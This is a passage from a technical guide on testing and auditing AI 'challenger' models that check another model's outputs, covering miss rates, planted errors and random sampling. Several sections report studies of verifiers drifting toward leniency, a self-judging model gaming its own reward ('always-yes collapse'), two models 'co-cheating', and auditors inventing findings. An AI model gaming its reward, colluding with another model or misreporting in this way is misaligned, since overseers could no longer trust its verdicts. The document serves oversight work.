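A challenger may work through many cases in one long conversation, with its earlier verdicts and the repairs that followed still in its context when it judges the next output. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, measured the effect of this context on three open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Each model judged step-by-step mathematics solutions that people had marked as right or wrong. Some judgements came after a complete episode in which the same model had audited a different solution and then carried out a repair, and others came after an unrelated exchange of the same length.

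The earlier episode lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the unrelated exchange, across all three models and all five wordings of the instructions. The models also missed slightly more errors. The table uses the main wording and compares judgements made after an earlier episode with judgements made with no earlier conversation.

| Model | Fall in false-alarm rate | Miss rate without the episode | Miss rate with the episode |
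| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.8 points | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.5 points | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 6.5 points | 3.1% | 4.3% |

Mazaheri and Mazaheri used signal detection theory to separate changes in leniency from changes in the ability to tell right from wrong. The models became more lenient in every combination of model and wording, and the study detected no improvement in ability in any of them. But its test for ability was only half as sensitive as its test for leniency, so it could have missed a small improvement.

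More leniency can be an advantage. Ministral initially flagged 69% of the correct solutions, and when one of the researchers read 50 of these false alarms, 41 were simply mistaken. For 1,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong, Ministral's figures imply about 58 fewer false alarms and one more missed error. Many organisations would accept that trade, though probably not where a single missed error could do great harm. But the threshold changed without anyone deciding to change it. A team that reads only the flagged outputs would notice fewer false alarms and could easily conclude that its challenger had become more accurate.

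The effect may not be general. Mazaheri and Mazaheri left out two Gemma models because the models' false-alarm rates barely changed with instructions to be strict or lenient. On one of these models, the earlier episode slightly increased the false-alarm rate. With reasoning switched on, the two Qwen models raised far fewer false alarms, and the earlier episode removed about a fifth of those that remained.

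Telling a challenger that someone else wrote the output may not be enough to keep it strict. Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite an experiment by Khullar and colleagues in which AI monitors were more lenient toward work presented as their own. The leniency depended on where the work appeared in the conversation, which fits Tsui's results. Telling the monitors that the work was theirs did not alone make them more lenient.

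### One set of weights in both roles

The weights were fixed in the cases so far, but training can make the problem worse if one model both produces the outputs and supplies the verdicts that reward them. Dash, Clavier and colleagues studied this in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) with Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Each prompt contained several requirements, such as a maximum length or a word to avoid, which another model had turned into a checklist. Each response's reward was the share of checklist items that the verifier marked as satisfied.

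With a separate, fixed verifier, the model can earn more only by producing responses that the verifier rates more highly. When the same weights do both jobs, an update can raise the reward in two ways:

change in reward = effect of producing different responses + effect of judging the same responses more generously

The training objective contains only the total, so it does not favour better responses over softer judgements. At the extreme, the verifier answers "yes" to almost every item, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse". β then approaches 100%. The shared starting point makes this collapse more likely, because the responses the model most readily produces are also the ones it is most likely to overrate.

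Dash and colleagues measured performance with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a simple program can check. Over 400 training steps, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% while the reward it gave itself rose, so anyone tracking only the reward would have thought training was going well.

A further set of runs helps to separate shared weights from shared training. In these, Dash and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and varied which model it was. After 200 steps, the results were:

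| Fixed verifier | IFEval score |
| --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 73.9% |
| Copy of the starting model | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.0% |

The fixed copy started with the same weights as the model in training, and it neither helped nor did harm. The collapse therefore seems to require a verifier that changes along with the model it judges. The copy may have failed to help because it missed the same errors as the model it was judging, or because it was a weaker verifier than the two GPT-OSS models.

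Dash and colleagues also stabilised the shared model by training it as a verifier on examples with known correct verdicts and on its own recent responses, taking several votes on each checklist item, and penalising "yes" votes on responses that had failed overall. The best version scored 77.0% after 100 steps. This improvement on the starting point depended on labelled examples from outside the loop.

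A fixed challenger can't become more lenient in this way, but a primary model trained on the challenger's flags can still get worse, as Rajput and colleagues' retraining experiment showed.

### Two models that learn from each other

Giving the two roles to separate models does not solve the problem if each learns from the other. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines Dr. Zero, a training method that uses two models. A proposer reads source documents and writes questions with answers. A solver makes five attempts at each question using a search tool, and it learns to match the proposer's answers, which nobody checks against the documents. The proposer gets the highest reward if exactly one attempt matches its answer, which is supposed to indicate a hard but solvable question, and no reward if none or all of them match.

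This lets a mistake spread from the proposer to the solver. Suppose the proposer misreads a document and writes a wrong answer. At first the solver never matches it, so the proposer earns nothing for the question. But the solver also trains on that answer and may start to repeat the mistake on later questions from the same document. Some of its attempts then match the proposer's wrong answers, and the proposer collects the reward for a hard but solvable question.

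Chen and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 in this way, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, for three rounds. Afterwards, they had a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, compare the saved answers with the source documents. It reached a verdict on about 86% of them. They could then track several quantities that the training loop itself can't distinguish:

- Agreement is the share of the solver's answers that match the proposer's.
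- Solver accuracy is the share of the solver's answers that are right.
- False agreement is the share of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer.
- Lost credit is the share of cases in which the solver is right but the proposer's answer is wrong.

Agreement and solver accuracy both include every case in which the two models are right. Agreement also includes the false agreements, and solver accuracy also includes the lost credit, so:

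agreement − solver accuracy = false agreement − lost credit

Agreement is therefore a fair guide to accuracy only while false agreement and lost credit are about equal. False agreement rose from 0.4% in the first round to 6.1% in the third for the smaller model, and from 0.3% to 8.8% for the larger one. The table gives third-round figures for the standard method and a variant called CrossFit.

| Model and method | Agreement | Solver accuracy | False agreement | Lost credit |
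| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, standard | 71.0% | 66.9% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| 9B, standard | 75.2% | 68.9% | 8.8% | 2.5% |
| 4B, CrossFit | 67.9% | 68.6% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 9B, CrossFit | 70.9% | 71.2% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Under the standard method, agreement overstated the solver's accuracy by about 4 points for the smaller model and 6 for the larger. A team that treated agreement as a pass would miss 18% of the solver's wrong answers with the smaller model and 28% with the larger. Chen and colleagues call this "co-cheating" but stress that it does not imply intent to coordinate. The reward and the shared training data are enough to produce it.

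CrossFit divides the source documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. Questions from one group then go to the solver trained on the other, so a solver can't agree with a mistake because it learned the same mistake from the same document. The main solver still trains on everything. Compared with the standard method, CrossFit raised the main solver's average score on seven search benchmarks from 40% to 49% for the smaller model and from 43% to 51% for the larger.

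A separate evaluator was not enough by itself. Chen and colleagues tested this on a fixed set of 3,000 questions, where the standard arrangement produced false agreement of 5.8% and 7.3% for the two model sizes. A separate solver trained on answers from the same documents did no better, at 6.4% and 8.7%. Dividing the questions at random helped only a little, because questions about one document could still land in both groups. Dividing them by document reduced false agreement to 0.4% and 0.1%. Repeated checks by the same model also achieved little. In the full training runs, a variant that asked the model for six more answers to each question, and kept only questions on which these agreed, still ended with false agreement of 5.7% and 7.2%.

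These were single training runs with small models, and a model did the auditing instead of people. But the difference between the two kinds of separate solver is large and appears at both sizes. An organisation that trains its own challenger should therefore check where the challenger's training verdicts came from. If they came from the primary, or from a model that learned from it, using different weights may add little independence.

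### How far this applies to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used open models far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and some of their results carry over to those systems better than others.

The self-correction blind spot is the least likely to appear in today's leading systems, because they reason before they answer, and training open models to do so nearly eliminated it. Tsui did find the blind spot in two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, but both are now old. The test is hard to repeat because most commercial models don't let outsiders insert text into the model's own response.

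The family effect is more likely to persist. Lu and colleagues found that self-checking became less useful as models improved, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, regardless of developer. If both trends continue, a frontier model will be poor at detecting its own remaining errors, and a rival developer's model may be only somewhat better. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model Lu and colleagues tested had 72 billion parameters.

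Roy and Singh's single-model pair did better than the primary alone, which is direct evidence that a strong commercial model can usefully check itself. They did not try another developer's model as the challenger, so their test can't show how many of the remaining errors a less closely related model would have caught. Song's experiment also used a commercial model, but it compared only sessions of the same model. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested no commercial models, so the effect of earlier repairs on a frontier challenger is still unknown.

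Always-yes collapse and co-cheating both come from how the reward works, so a larger model with the same training set-up would face the same incentives, although better safeguards could contain them. An organisation that rents both models from a developer usually can't find out whether either has learned from the other's verdicts, as it could if it had trained them itself, so it has to measure the miss rate on its own outputs.

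## Testing a challenger on known errors before relying on it

An organisation can measure a challenger's miss rate before relying on it by testing it on known errors. One way is to give the primary tasks that have an answer key, hide the key from the challenger, and count how many of the primary's wrong answers the challenger passes. This uses errors the primary made naturally, but answer keys exist only for some kinds of work. Another way is to plant errors in good outputs and count how many the challenger passes. This suits almost any kind of work, but the planted errors aren't ones the primary made.

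### Tasks with an answer key

The procedure is short:

1. Choose tasks that resemble the real work and have answers that people established without either model. Private or very recent tasks are best, because both models may have seen public ones in training.
2. Run the primary with its normal settings and mark each output against the key.
3. Give the challenger all the outputs, right and wrong, with the prompt and background material it will have in use.
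4. Count the wrong outputs it passes and the right outputs it flags.

The precision of the estimated miss rate depends on how many wrong outputs the primary produces. If it errs on 100 of 1,000 tasks and the challenger passes 30 of those errors, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 22% to 40%. If the primary errs on only 2% of tasks, collecting 100 errors for the same precision would take about 5,000 tasks. Harder tasks produce errors faster, but those errors may differ from the ones the primary makes in ordinary work.

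Answer keys also contain mistakes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five collections of solutions in which experts marked the errors. For the medical collection, two clinicians answered each of 319 exam questions without seeing the key, and on 97 of them neither chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues set those 97 questions aside as unreliable. If they had kept them, a challenger that rightly objected to a mistaken official answer would have appeared to raise a false alarm.

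The marking rule can cause as much trouble as the answer key. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a system that answers questions from databases. The benchmark's rule accepts an answer only if its results are identical to the reference results, and it marked 54% of the answers correct. It rejected some right answers because they were in a different form, such as 0.83 instead of 83%. Venkat and Anjali had another model re-mark the answers by meaning. Marking by meaning is more sensible, but here it makes the ground truth depend on a model's judgement, so people need to check a sample. In the pilot, two people agreed with the model on all ten answers they checked.

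A tester should also record whether the challenger found the actual error. In *FindTheFlaws*, GPT-4o was close to the best models at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but much worse at identifying the flaw. If a challenger flags an output for the wrong reason, a person may still review it, but the explanation won't help the primary model correct the error.

One of the *FindTheFlaws* collections shows how testing models against an answer key can expose a gap that several of them share. It includes arguments by older GPT models about the grammar of Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. All five models that Recchia and colleagues tested were well below a human expert at judging the sentences in these arguments, though they did about as well as the experts on surgery and law. The five models, now old, came from three developers. A team that had compared them only with one another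 would have seen no sign of the gap.

### Planting errors in good outputs

A planted-error test takes more preparation:

1. List the kinds of error that matter, starting with ones the primary has made before, and define several levels of severity for each.
2. Collect outputs that people have checked, and leave some of them unchanged as clean cases.
3. Insert an error into each of the others, and record where it is and why it is wrong.
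4. Confirm that the challenger could detect the error from the material it will receive.
5. Remove any trace of the editing, and mix the altered outputs with the clean ones.
6. Count an error as caught only if the challenger identifies it, and report the misses for each kind of error alongside the false alarms.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, followed most of these steps with 30 recent scientific papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They planted 357 errors of four types at three levels of severity. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies with four errors in each. A model proposed each edit, and a program accepted it only if the passage to be changed occurred exactly once in the paper, the edit changed it and the document still compiled. Eleven AI reviewing systems read all the copies, and a twelfth read only the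 astrophysics ones. The models cost about $930 to run, so most organisations could afford a test of this kind.

Severity is hard to define. In the machine-learning papers, the reviewers found 71% of the "subtle" general errors but only 45% of the "clear" ones. The subtle errors were trivial but easy to spot, such as typos, while the clear ones included methods that did not match the results. A tester who ranks errors by harm should expect a different ranking by detection rate.

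A challenger will look worse than it is if the test includes errors it could not have detected. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, altered figures in the accounts of 43 large American companies, and excluded 119 of the 1,942 cases from the results because the altered figure did not appear in the version that the models would read. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in conference papers and left the contradicting evidence in place. For example, an altered abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results section still gave 2.25.

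An error can also be too easy to detect because of how the tester inserted it. Panda's program changed figures by a set percentage, so $532 million might become $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 detected every altered figure in this form, and it mentioned the odd decimals in some of its explanations. When Panda rounded the altered figures, detection fell to 79%.

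The test should use the same prompt the challenger will have in production, because the wording of the request can reveal that a case is a test, or at least change how carefully the challenger reads. In Alharbi's study, the two older open models found 12% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when also told to cross-check figures and claims.

The test should also use the production workload. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) asked a model to find foreign material planted in documents. It found half of the insertions in single documents but under 3% in large batches, where it also reported absurdities that were in none of the documents, such as a "telepathic squirrel". A tester who only counted the model's findings could have mistaken some of these inventions for successes.

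### What the AI reviewers detected

The table shows the share of planted errors that four of the systems found in the astrophysics papers. The first three are single models with long, detailed instructions. The fourth, Skepthical, is Zubeldia and colleagues' system. It combines models from three developers, runs code to check calculations and retrieves cited papers.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
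| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

All three single models missed about 80% or more of the citation errors. This is the most useful result, but the overall rate hides it. The models had only the paper under review, so they could not check what the cited sources said. In the machine-learning papers, though, GPT-5.5 found 58% of the citation errors, probably because it knew more of that literature. Claude Code, a coding agent, could download the cited papers but never did so while reviewing the astrophysics papers, so access to sources does not guarantee that a model will check them.

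Alharbi's results were just as uneven. With the ordinary prompt and no figures, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, but neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models to decide whether each review had identified each error. One of the researchers repeated this by hand for one paper and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel counted the error as identified and the researcher did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

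### Perfect detection can mean flagging everything

Panda compared 14 models on 105 sets of accounts, of which 62 contained a planted error and 43 were clean. Ten of the models detected at least 98% of the errors, but nine of those ten also flagged at least 95% of the clean sets, and seven flagged all 105 sets.

A quick check is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. Medical researchers call the result Youden's index, and it is zero for a challenger that flags everything or flags at random.

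| Model | Errors detected | Clean accounts flagged | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% | 29 points |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% | 19 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| GPT-5.5 and six others | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Gemma detected the smallest share of errors but has the second-best difference. These results come from the version with the odd decimals, which overstates what some of the models can do. Claude Sonnet 4's 79% on rounded figures, still with no false alarms, is a better guide. With only 43 cases, though, its true false-alarm rate could be up to about 8%.

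Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its false alarms and found that in 39 of 41 cases it had calculated a real discrepancy and misunderstood it. In Cisco's accounts, for example, it added up cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and objected that total current assets were $35 billion. The totals differed because the simplified accounts left out the other current assets. The prompt had listed such sums as things to check, which probably encouraged the mistake. A better prompt might therefore have made some of these models usable. A test without clean cases would not have revealed the problem.

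Clean cases are harder to find for long documents, because real documents usually contain faults. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and the adjudicators judged only 3% of the objections clearly false. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore report the share of objections that are false, which differs from the false-alarm rate used here.

### What planted errors leave out

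OpenAI encountered the difference between planted and natural errors when it built CriticGPT, an early challenger based on GPT-4. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers described each bug and were asked to confirm that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on those ratings. It caught far more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

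McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had noticed. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the basic version of CriticGPT had a larger advantage over ordinary ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that the programmers had rarely inserted. Its score on inserted bugs therefore overstated how much training had improved its checking of ChatGPT's work.

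The natural bugs were also a selected group, because a person had already caught each one. McAleese and colleagues found them less severe than the inserted bugs and easier for people to spot. To look for errors that people had missed, they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer who read its critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. Any collection limited to natural errors that people noticed will leave out faults like these.

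McAleese and colleagues tested an early critic on GPT-4's programming-contest solutions that had failed a test suite. The critic could not spot the bugs and did not significantly help people tell failed solutions from working ones. The problems were much harder than CriticGPT's usual material, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using natural rather than inserted errors. It does show that a critic can do well on inserted bugs and still fail on errors from its own model family.

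Planted errors are limited to the kinds their creator thought to include. In *FINVERBENCH*, a program created them by changing one number at a time. People and models can produce more varied errors, but they also tend to favor certain types. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared bugs written by a model with bugs from real students. Faulty conditions and faulty boundaries made up 68% of the model's bugs, while the students' errors were more varied and often fitted no category. Human annotators nevertheless mistook 84% of the model's submissions for human work and rated them more plausible than the real ones. Reading planted errors one at a time is therefore a poor way to check whether the whole set is realistic.

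Natural errors can also be hard to plant because nothing in the output looks wrong. Venkat and Anjali give the illustrative case of a query that counts the sites in one state by reading a location column. It returns 2 instead of 213 because staff stopped filling in that column years ago. The system they tested had a separate check for each of several expected failures, such as missing tables or unsupported numbers. On real answers, its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones came almost entirely from whether repeated attempts agreed, rather than from those checks.

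Obvious errors inflate the score further. The model that Parekh and colleagues tested found 75% of absurd insertions but only half of the passages with reversed meaning. Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones, as OpenAI's deliberately difficult bugs were, so the miss rate on planted errors may be higher or lower than the miss rate on natural ones.

A more serious problem arises when a model related to the challenger plants the errors. To plant an error deliberately, a model has to distinguish the correct version from the wrong one. It will never deliberately plant a mistake that it treats as true, and a challenger from the same family probably treats many of the same mistakes as true, for the reasons given in the previous section. The test then leaves out the errors that the pair is most likely to miss. There can be many of these. Tsui's models missed most of their own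 uncorrected errors, even when the errors appeared in a user's message.

A weakness of Alharbi's study is that Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, served as one of the two reviewers and judged which errors the reviews had found. In the test without figures, Pixtral found 36% of the contradictory numbers, while the other reviewer, Qwen2.5-VL, found 1%. Pixtral may be better at finding such errors, or it may more easily recognise the kind of error it would itself propose.

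Zubeldia and colleagues used models from two developers to plant errors, which reduces the problem. But the papers they used, like Alharbi's, were ordinary research submissions, not the output of a chosen primary model. The results show how well the reviewers detect certain errors, but not which errors a particular primary and challenger would both miss.

### Comparing planted and natural errors

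An evaluator can expose the gap by running both tests on the same kind of work, with the same challenger and prompt, and comparing the miss rates for each type of error. The natural errors must come from an answer key or a random audit, because a set of errors that someone happened to notice would leave out the hardest ones. The figures below are invented.

| Type of error | Share of the primary's natural errors | Miss rate when planted | Miss rate when natural |
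| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong figure | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Unsupported claim | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Misread question | 20% | None planted | 80% |
| All errors | 100% | 10% | 32% |

The planted test used equal numbers of wrong figures and unsupported claims, and the challenger missed 10% of them. It missed 20% of the natural errors of those two types, so the planted versions were too easy. Including misread questions, which nobody had thought to plant, raises its miss rate on natural errors to 32%. Better planting could make the test harder, but only natural errors would have revealed that it lacked misread questions.

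A gap like this does not prove that the two models share a blind spot, because misread questions may be hard for any checker.

For narrow tasks, a tester can directly measure how well planted errors cover natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a test with 100 multiplication mistakes that a model had made. For each mistake, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same step, and in nearly all cases these included the real mistake. Errors in a legal summary can take too many forms for exact matching, so the tester has to compare categories instead. If many natural errors fall into an "other" category and no planted ones do, the planted set may be missing kinds of errors that occur naturally.

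Even without natural errors for comparison, a planted-error test can justify rejecting a challenger, because one that accepts reversed conclusions in a test is unlikely to catch them in use. The test can also show that a challenger needs access to cited sources, or that a new prompt catches more errors only because it leads the challenger to flag more of everything, including correct claims. In the astrophysics papers, replacing a one-sentence request with a short set of instructions raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 61% to 69%, but the share of its objections that were false also rose, from 9% to 17%.

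The false-alarm rate is the figure most likely to remain accurate in use, because it is measured on unaltered outputs and doesn't depend on anyone's skill at inventing mistakes. If the clean cases are typical of the primary model's correct outputs, the organisation can use the rate to estimate how many false alarms its staff will have to handle.

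## Drawing a random audit and estimating what the challenger misses

Answer keys and planted errors test a challenger before it goes into use. To estimate how many errors it misses in real work, people have to check a random sample of the outputs, including ones it passed.

### Why checking the flagged outputs is not enough

Every error the challenger misses is in an output it passed, so you can't estimate its miss rate by reviewing only the flagged outputs, which often go to a person anyway.

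Medical researchers call the resulting mistake verification bias. It occurs when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose screening test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five are found to have the disease. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But patients with abnormal scans were much more likely to have a biopsy. Scaling up the biopsy results within each group gives about 67 cases with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the scan detects only 57% of all cases.

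The same thing happens with language models. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, had a small model label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote postings, and a check of the flagged postings would have shown high precision, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It detected remote work when a short posting announced it at the top but often missed a single mention in a long posting. Better-paid jobs had longer postings, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. The errors a challenger catches may likewise be a poor guide to the kinds it misses.

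A subtler version of the bias arises when an organisation checks the two groups by different standards, for example when experts grade the flagged outputs but a passed output counts as right unless a customer complains. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a screening test look better than it is in both respects. Complaints reveal only the errors customers notice, and customers may miss a plausible error just as the challenger did.

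### Drawing the sample

A sound audit takes four steps:

1. After both models have finished, choose outputs with random numbers that neither model could have predicted.
2. Sample the passed and flagged outputs separately, and record the rate for each.
3. Have people grade the outputs without seeing the challenger's verdict.
4. Weight each error they find by the inverse of its output's chance of selection.

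Checking every hundredth output is a poor substitute for random selection, because the interval can line up with a pattern in the work, such as a batch that arrives at the same time each day. If a model could predict which outputs people would check, it might also handle them differently, and the audit results would apply only to the audited outputs.

Separate sampling rates are useful because errors are common among flagged outputs, so a small sample is enough there. Errors are rare among passed outputs, which are also far more numerous, so most of the uncertainty comes from that group. Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence and need to estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found, which corresponds to 1 − β. In a range of simulated searches, Webber (2012), *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that drawing 20%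 of the sample from the retrieved documents and 80% from the rest gave close to the narrowest interval for recall. This split gives a less precise estimate of the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, which corresponds to the share of a challenger's flags that are justified.

Graders who know that the challenger flagged an output will look harder for a fault. In Farahat's study, a reader's labels for job postings tracked pay about three times as steeply when the reader could see the salaries as when they were hidden, though the difference was suggestive but not conclusive. But deleting every sentence that mentioned pay also removed the evidence about remote work from 6% to 12% of the postings. An auditor should therefore remove the challenger's verdict and comments but keep everything needed to judge the output. Graders also need the version that the challenger saw, since a flagged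 output may have changed afterwards.

The weighting in the last step corrects for the unequal selection rates. An output with a 1-in-20 chance of selection represents 20 outputs, so an error in it counts as 20 errors. This works for any mixture of rates, as long as the auditor records them and every output has some chance of selection.

### A month with 100,000 outputs

Suppose a challenger examines 100,000 outputs in a month, flags 6,000 and passes 94,000. Graders check 1,500 of the 100,000 outputs, divided between the flagged and passed groups in Webber's proportions.

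| | Flagged | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs in the month | 6,000 | 94,000 |
| Outputs audited | 300 | 1,200 |
| Outputs that each audited one represents | 20 | 78.3 |
| Errors found | 210 | 24 |
| Estimated errors in the month | 4,200 | 1,880 |

The challenger caught about 4,200 errors and missed about 1,880, so:

β = 1,880 ÷ (4,200 + 1,880) = 31%

From the same figures, the primary's error rate, q, is 6,080 in 100,000, or 6.1%, and escaped errors are 1.9% of all outputs. The other 90 audited flags were false alarms. They represent 1,800 false alarms in the month, or 1.9% of the 93,920 correct outputs.

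The graders found 234 errors, and the challenger had missed 24 of them. Without the weights, the estimated miss rate would be 24 ÷ 234, or about 10%, which is far too low.

The estimate of 31% is uncertain, mainly because it rests on 24 errors. A 95% confidence interval for the error rate among passed outputs runs from about 1.35% to 2.96%, or between 1,270 and 2,780 escaped errors. With 4,200 caught errors, β could be from 23% to 40%. The flagged sample adds little uncertainty, since its margin of error would move β only between 29% and 33%.

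Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many audits of passed outputs. With 4,800 audits and the same error rate, the interval would run from about 27% to 36%. Estimates for individual types of error are less precise. If six of the 24 errors were wrong figures, the month's total of escaped wrong figures could be from about 220 to 1,020. Estimating a single type usually requires combining several months of audits.

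The formula for the interval can also matter. The usual textbook method assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically around the truth, which fails when the sample contains few errors. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, this method's 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one real search, the method gave a range of 49% to 107%. Webber instead recommends using a computer to repeatedly draw plausible totals for the two groups, consistent with the sample, calculate recall each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With 24 errors in the passed sample, the two methods give nearly the same answer, but with three they could differ considerably.

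These figures say how much error escapes, but not whether the two models' overlap is responsible, which is the subject of the next section.

### When errors are rare

If a random audit of n passed outputs finds no errors, the error rate among all passed outputs could still reasonably be as high as about 3 ÷ n. When a share p of passed outputs is wrong, the chance that all n audited outputs are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. The table applies this rule to the same month, with 4,200 caught errors.

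| Passed outputs audited, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate among passed outputs | Escaped errors at that rate | β at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 2,820 | 40% |
| 300 | 1% | 940 | 18% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 235 | 5% |

If a team checks 100 outputs that its challenger passed and finds no errors, the challenger could still be missing two in five errors.

When an audit finds only one or two errors, one more or one fewer can also change the estimate a lot. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the scan's estimated detection rate is 57% if five of the 40 biopsies after normal scans find disease, 77% if two do, 87% if one does and 100% if none do. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% detection after correcting for verification bias. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to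 70%.

Checking a larger share of outputs doesn't help unless it finds more of the missed errors. In one of Cronin and Vickers's simulations, 60% of participants had the definitive test, but almost none of them had low screening results. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time, which was worse than in simulations where 10% of participants were tested.

Small samples also tend to make the system under test look better than it is. For a search that found 25% of the relevant documents, Webber calculated that samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents would give an average recall estimate of 31%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system and report a single figure with no interval have a perverse incentive to keep the sample small, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a missed document.

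As the primary model improves, its errors become rarer and the audit has to grow. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves several limits of this kind. They concern calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so they don't apply directly to a miss rate. If m is the number of labelled examples and ε is the model's error rate, the smallest achievable error in estimating calibration, in the worst case, shrinks roughly as:

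(L × ε ÷ m)^(1/3)

Here L limits how quickly the calibration gap can change with confidence. Because of the cube root, halving the estimation error takes eight times as many labels. If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test, the rate improves to the square root of ε ÷ m, and halving the error takes four times as many labels.

Wang also proves that when m × ε is below about 1, no method can reliably detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate itself. The same threshold makes sense for an audit, because m × ε is the expected number of errors in the audited sample. With an error rate of 2% among passed outputs, 50 audits turn up one error on average. At 0.1%, finding one takes 1,000 audits on average, and finding 24, the number in the worked example, takes 24,000.

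Wang also shows that, without any true labels, estimates of calibration can be badly wrong no matter how many model verdicts they use. The proof compares two situations, one in which the model's confidence matches its accuracy and one in which it is far off. Without labels, both produce the same data, so any method gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about at least one. The same reasoning applies to a challenger's counts of flags and passes. This is a worst-case result, and model verdicts can still be useful. In Wang's tests, models were more often right when they were more confident. An auditor can use such signals, but only together with some labels.

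### Mistakes by the graders

So far we have calculated as if the graders were always right. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

In the worked example, graders like these would mark about 118 of the 1,176 right outputs in the passed sample as wrong, and they would find only 11 of the 24 real errors. The estimate of β would then be 83% instead of 31%. False alarms cause most of this distortion, because right outputs are far more common than wrong ones among those the challenger passed. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would add about 12 false errors to the 24 real ones.

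Fixing this takes little work. A more senior person can recheck every error that the graders report, since there are only a few hundred. Someone also has to regrade a random sample of the outputs that the graders accepted. Rechecking only the reported errors is itself a form of verification bias, because it can't reveal errors that the graders missed.

Errors that the graders miss do less harm if they miss the same share in flagged and passed outputs, because both totals then shrink by the same proportion and the estimate of β doesn't change. That is unlikely, because errors that got past the challenger are probably harder for people to notice too. If the graders found 90% of the errors in flagged outputs but only half of those in passed outputs, the estimate of β would be 20%.

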